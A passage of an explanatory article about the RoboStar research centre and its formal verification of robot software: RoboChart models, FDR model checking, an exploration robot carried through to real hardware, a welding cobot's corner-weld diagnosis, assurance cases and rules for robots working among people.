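The researchers' theory of processes originally recorded a history as a list of events. They generalised it to allow other kinds of history, including quantities that vary continuously with time. Isabelle/UTP then proved all the existing laws again in minutes. The researchers estimated that doing this on paper would have taken weeks.

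This mostly helps people who develop the theory. An engineer who wants to derive a program still has to learn Circus. In 2023 the group planned an editor that would let industrial developers apply the laws without working in a heavyweight theorem prover.

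## How does RoboStar verify a robot's software, and how far does the evidence go?

RoboStar lets engineers draw the kind of diagrams many of them already use, and its software translates these into mathematics, so they can check a design without learning Circus. The work began with RoboCalc, which the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded. Cavalcanti led the project, and her co-investigators were Woodcock and Jon Timmis, who was then in York's electronics department. By 2017 the team could generate control software for simulated swarms. In *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (2017), Li, Miyazawa and colleagues reported ten trials with twenty simulated robots, which gathered into a single cluster every time.

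RoboStar resulted from Cavalcanti's 2018 Royal Academy of Engineering chair. The Academy describes the chair scheme as long-term support for researchers developing emerging technologies, and Cavalcanti told Scientific Computing World that its mandate was to create a centre of excellence.

### The centre and its projects

RoboStar's website lists members at York, Sheffield and King's College in the UK, and in Brazil, Denmark, France, Germany and Norway. Augusto Sampaio, who was in the reading group that led to Circus, heads the Brazilian branch. On 9 October 2026 the centre announced a new team in Manchester under Louise Dennis, who works on autonomy and ethics. She had already published work linking RoboChart, the centre's main notation, to software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions.

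Cavalcanti leads only some of the nine projects on the website. She was principal investigator of RoboCalc, and she shares that role with Rob Hierons in RoboTest, which develops ways to generate tests automatically. She is also an investigator on two £3 million projects in the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, one on verifiability led by Mohammad Mousavi and one on resilience led by Radu Calinescu at York. Peter Gorm Larsen of Aarhus University leads RoboSAPIENS, an EU project on robots that adapt safely to unexpected changes. Cavalcanti and Woodcock are its York investigators, and York's part includes modelling and verifying the project's software architecture and case studies.

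### From a diagram to a deadlock check

A RoboChart model is a diagram of states, such as exploring and turning, with arrows for the transitions between them. Engineers draw it in an editor called RoboTool. The model includes the robot's hardware only as a list of events that the sensors can report and operations, such as moving forward, that the software can call.

Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software*, took one small robot from diagram to hardware. Cavalcanti and Woodcock were both on the team. The robot explores an arena, avoids obstacles, heads for a charging station when its battery is low and stops on command. Here is the part of the model that deals with obstacles, slightly simplified:

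```
Exploring        obstacle detected     →  Avoiding
Avoiding         time to turn is up    →  ExploringAgain
ExploringAgain   obstacle detected     →  AvoidingAgain
AvoidingAgain    has moved far enough  →  Avoiding
AvoidingAgain    has hardly moved      →  GettingOut
GettingOut       time to reverse is up →  Exploring
any of these     command received      →  Finish
```

RoboTool translates the diagram into a version of CSP with an extra event, *tock*, which marks the passing of one unit of time. To check for deadlock, the engineer writes one line, in which *Movement* is the name of the state machine:

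```
assertion A0: Movement is deadlock-free
```

RoboTool then runs the model checker FDR and produces a report. FDR found no deadlock in this robot's software and no livelock, a fault in which a program keeps taking internal steps and never responds to its surroundings. The engineers only had to draw the model to get both results.

Requirements that are particular to one robot take more effort, because someone has to write them in CSP. The first requirement for this robot was that it stop when it receives a command. In words, the specification and the check look like this:

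```
R1 = any events, until cmd occurs; then call Stop, and nothing more
assertion A2: VCModule refines R1
```

*VCModule* is the complete model, and refinement means much the same as in Circus, so the model may do only what R1 permits. The check succeeded. But R1 covers only the software: it requires the program to call the stop operation at once, and it treats the call as taking no time. The model leaves out the motors and the floor, so the check doesn't show how long the wheels take to stop turning.

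The finished model met all four of its requirements, but earlier versions did not. One requirement was that the robot read its odometer, which measures the distance it has travelled, as soon as it detects an obstacle. FDR found a sequence of events in which the robot began to turn before taking the reading. The robot compares consecutive readings to determine whether it is stuck. If it has moved 30 centimetres between two obstacles but the second reading is an old value from before the first reading, the difference is zero or negative, so the robot reverses although it is not stuck.

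An earlier version could also request odometer readings for ever and never accept a command. The researchers fixed both faults by making the robot take one reading as soon as it enters either avoiding state. Each check in FDR took a couple of seconds on a desktop computer.

### Simulators, real robots and tests

RoboTool also generates C++ code from the diagram. In each control cycle the program reads the sensors, runs the state machine until no further transition is possible, and sets the motors. The generator that Li and colleagues used could handle only one controller with one state machine, so it covered less of RoboChart than the model checker did.

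They first ran the code on a simulated e-puck, a wheeled robot about seven centimetres across, in a square arena 1.5 metres wide. In one trial the robot met an obstacle at step 10, received a command at step 20 while it was still turning, and stopped immediately. The same code then ran unchanged on a real e-puck. It also ran on the hexaberry, a robot from York built around a Raspberry Pi computer, though the researchers had to write some of the code for its sensors and movements themselves.

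Infrared light from the beacon disturbed the real robots' proximity sensors, so they swerved to avoid obstacles that were not there. The model did not include this problem. The researchers reduced the interference by synchronising the beacon with the robots' control cycle. They also had to set a different turning time for the simulator and for each robot. Roboticists call such differences between a model or simulation and the real machine the reality gap.

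Li and colleagues plot the robots' speeds in two simulated trials and four physical ones. They argue that the simulated trials are representative because the software is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. That is reasonable for a simulator, but noisy sensors on physical robots make the inputs vary from run to run, and four trials are few. The trouble with the beacon supports Cavalcanti's view that proof cannot replace testing.

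RoboTest aims to generate the necessary tests from the same models. A test from a RoboChart model may need changes before it makes sense in a simulator, because RoboChart describes a robot as reacting to events one at a time, while a simulator works in cycles. In each cycle, it reads all the inputs, computes the outputs, and only then lets time pass. RoboSim, the centre's notation for simulations, follows this pattern.

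In 2026, according to RoboStar's *Publications*, Cavalcanti and Hierons published an automatic way to make these changes and proved it sound and complete. In testing, this usually means that a correct program passes every test and an incorrect program fails at least one. The proof covers simulations, not real robots.

### A welding robot with bad corners

The researchers designed the exploration robot themselves. Cavalcanti and four co-authors also studied a commercial machine, the IntelliWelder from the Norwegian company Pioneer Robotics, which was known to produce poor welds around corners (Murray, Anisi and colleagues, 2024, *Model Checking and Verification of Synchronisation Properties of Cobot Welding*). A robot arm moves the welding torch while a turntable rotates the workpiece, and the two have to move in step. If the torch moves too fast, the metal doesn't get hot enough to fuse properly,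 and if it moves too slowly, filler material builds up.

Since the machine already existed, the team worked backwards from its code to a RoboChart model with five state machines. Planning software gives the arm and the turntable a series of positions to reach, each with a target time. The modelled software chooses a suitable type of movement and reports a loss of synchronisation if the target time has already passed.

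To keep the number of states manageable, the researchers gave the arm two joints instead of six and allowed only the distances −1, 0 and 1. The arm had at most four positions to reach and the turntable two. They ran each of seven checks twice. In the first round, the time left for a movement could be 0, 1 or 2 units, so neither machine was ever late. In the second, it could be −1, 0 or 1, where −1 meant the target time had passed.

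| Property | Never late | Sometimes late |
|---|---|---|
| Each request to the turntable immediately produces a movement command | holds | fails |
| Each request to the arm immediately produces a movement command | holds | fails |
| The models of the arm and turntable never block the passage of time (two checks) | holds | fails |
| The software for the arm and turntable never terminates (two checks) | holds | fails |
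| The coordinating software never terminates if synchronisation is not lost | holds | holds |

The checks on the passage of time rule out models in which time stands still. Such a model could never be late with a command, so it would pass the first two checks for the wrong reason. The largest model had 5,060 states. Each check took at most 16 seconds, including less than one second for the search itself, on a computer with 64 processor cores and two tebibytes of memory.

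The software behaves correctly as long as the machines follow the plan, yet the real welds were bad, so Murray and colleagues concluded that the machines were probably deviating from it. The team recalibrated the whole system so that the real parts were where the planning software assumed them to be, and the corner welds improved markedly.

The diagnosis is useful, but the six failures support it less than they seem to. The software is designed to terminate when a target time has passed, so the checks were bound to fail once the researchers allowed a target time to pass. The failures do not show that the real arm was ever late. The researchers also assumed in their model that the planned movements were feasible, and a bad plan could have caused the same symptoms. The best evidence for the diagnosis is the better weld, which the researchers show in a photograph but do not measure.

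Simplifying a model can also hide faults. In a 2026 study that RoboStar lists, Hugo da Silva Araujo, Cavalcanti and others interviewed experienced roboticists and then ran an experiment with test models at different levels of detail. More detailed models found more faults and raised fewer false alarms, but took more effort to build. The study covered test models, which need not be as small as models for FDR, so simplification may well hide more faults in model checking.

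Verification with FDR also supports only some of RoboChart's data types, as Ye, Foster and Woodcock note in *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023). They used Isabelle to generate programs that let a user step through a model's behaviour, and found several problems in one RoboChart model. Cavalcanti was not an author of that paper, but in 2026 she, Fang Yan and others published an automated method for proving in Isabelle that a model is free of deadlock, even if it has infinitely many states. They tried it on three cases, including two industrial robots.

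### Adaptation, human rules and AI components

A proof about a robot's software may no longer apply once the software changes. This is a problem for assurance cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that companies in safety-critical industries use to show that a system is acceptably safe. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, including Cavalcanti, 2026) describes a method that automates most of the work of keeping the evidence up to date. An engineer enters each requirement in a template of controlled English. A tool then turns the requirement into a formal assertion, checks it with FDR, Isabelle or PRISM (a model checker that handles probabilities), and adds the result to the assurance case.

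One of their examples is a robot that searches for dangerous gas and drops a flag where it finds some. The requirement "If a dangerous gas is detected, the robot shall flag" becomes:

```
When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen.
```

The event *stop* is a signal that one part of the software sends after it classifies the gas as dangerous, so the check covers what the robot does after that point. The assurance case needs other evidence that the robot's artificial nose can detect the gas.

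A robot that changes its own software could use the same method to repeat the checks and reject an unsafe change. Yan and colleagues' case studies include a robot that removes screws and adapts when it encounters a new type of screw. If the requirements change, though, a person has to enter the new ones. In another interview, *Engineering trustworthy robots* in Scientific Computing World, Cavalcanti said the centre had pursued self-adaptation so that robots could deal with uncertainty more autonomously.

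Robots that work among people also have to respect human norms. Cavalcanti co-authored three 2026 papers on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. These requirements can conflict. For example, a care robot might be required to call a nurse if a patient falls, but forbidden to share information about a patient who has refused consent. If designers try to satisfy every rule in every conceivable case, the robot may end up with restrictions it hardly ever needs.

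Pedro Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and others gave designers a way to rank the rules instead. A higher rule can override a lower one outright, or only when the two conflict. The researchers defined both options in the version of CSP that RoboChart uses, and checked sample rules for an assistive robot with FDR. In a second paper, with Annabelle Partis as first author, the group presents a method for robots and other software agents to adapt the steps of a task to the norms of a particular user or place. The third paper is a tutorial about a robot that helps people to dress. FDR can find a conflict between the nurse rule and the consent rule, but people have to decide which rule matters more.

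Machine-learning components raise a different problem. Cavalcanti told Scientific Computing World that AI components are black boxes and that the main challenge is determining their specifications. Her approach is to describe mathematically how such a component behaves and use the description in an argument about the whole robot. "Safety is not a property of any single component of a system," in her view. A camera system that sometimes fails to detect people might be acceptable in a robot that also has a bumper and moves slowly. But the argument depends on knowing how often the camera fails, and Cavalcanti said the problem was far from solved. She pointed to RoboSAPIENS, which is developing deep-learning techniques to measure and reduce the uncertainty in a robot's analysis of its surroundings.

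### Programming last

In May 2025, Cavalcanti led a panel on safe laboratory robots at London Lab Live, RoboStar reported. In her interview with Scientific Computing World, she argued that roboticists tend to start with programming, which should be the last stage of software engineering. She wants engineers to write models and derive from them a single piece of code for both the simulator and the robot, because writing separate code for each may introduce errors.

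The e-puck shows that this is possible for a small robot. It is harder for robots that use ROS, the Robot Operating System, a popular framework in which separate programs control a robot by exchanging messages. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) say in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* that RoboTool generates C++ code but does not yet offer automatic deployment in ROS. They first posted the paper in August 2022, and the August 2026 version still includes this remark. Dennis, who now heads RoboStar's Manchester team, is a co-author.

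*Trustworthy ROS Software Architecture for Autonomous Drones Missions* (Shaukat, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), which Dennis and Cavalcanti both worked on, is the most direct reply so far to Luckcuck and colleagues' finding that automatic deployment was missing. It proposes a way of organising ROS software for firefighting drones so that it corresponds to a RoboChart model. This gives programmers a structure to follow, which should make it easier to keep the code and the model consistent, but it does not provide automatic deployment.

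Automatic code generation has gone further on a different kind of platform, a commercial embedded computer with a high safety certification. In a 2026 tutorial, Ribeiro, Cavalcanti and others generate code for this computer from a RoboSim model of a firefighting drone's safety function, the part of its software that guards against hazards.
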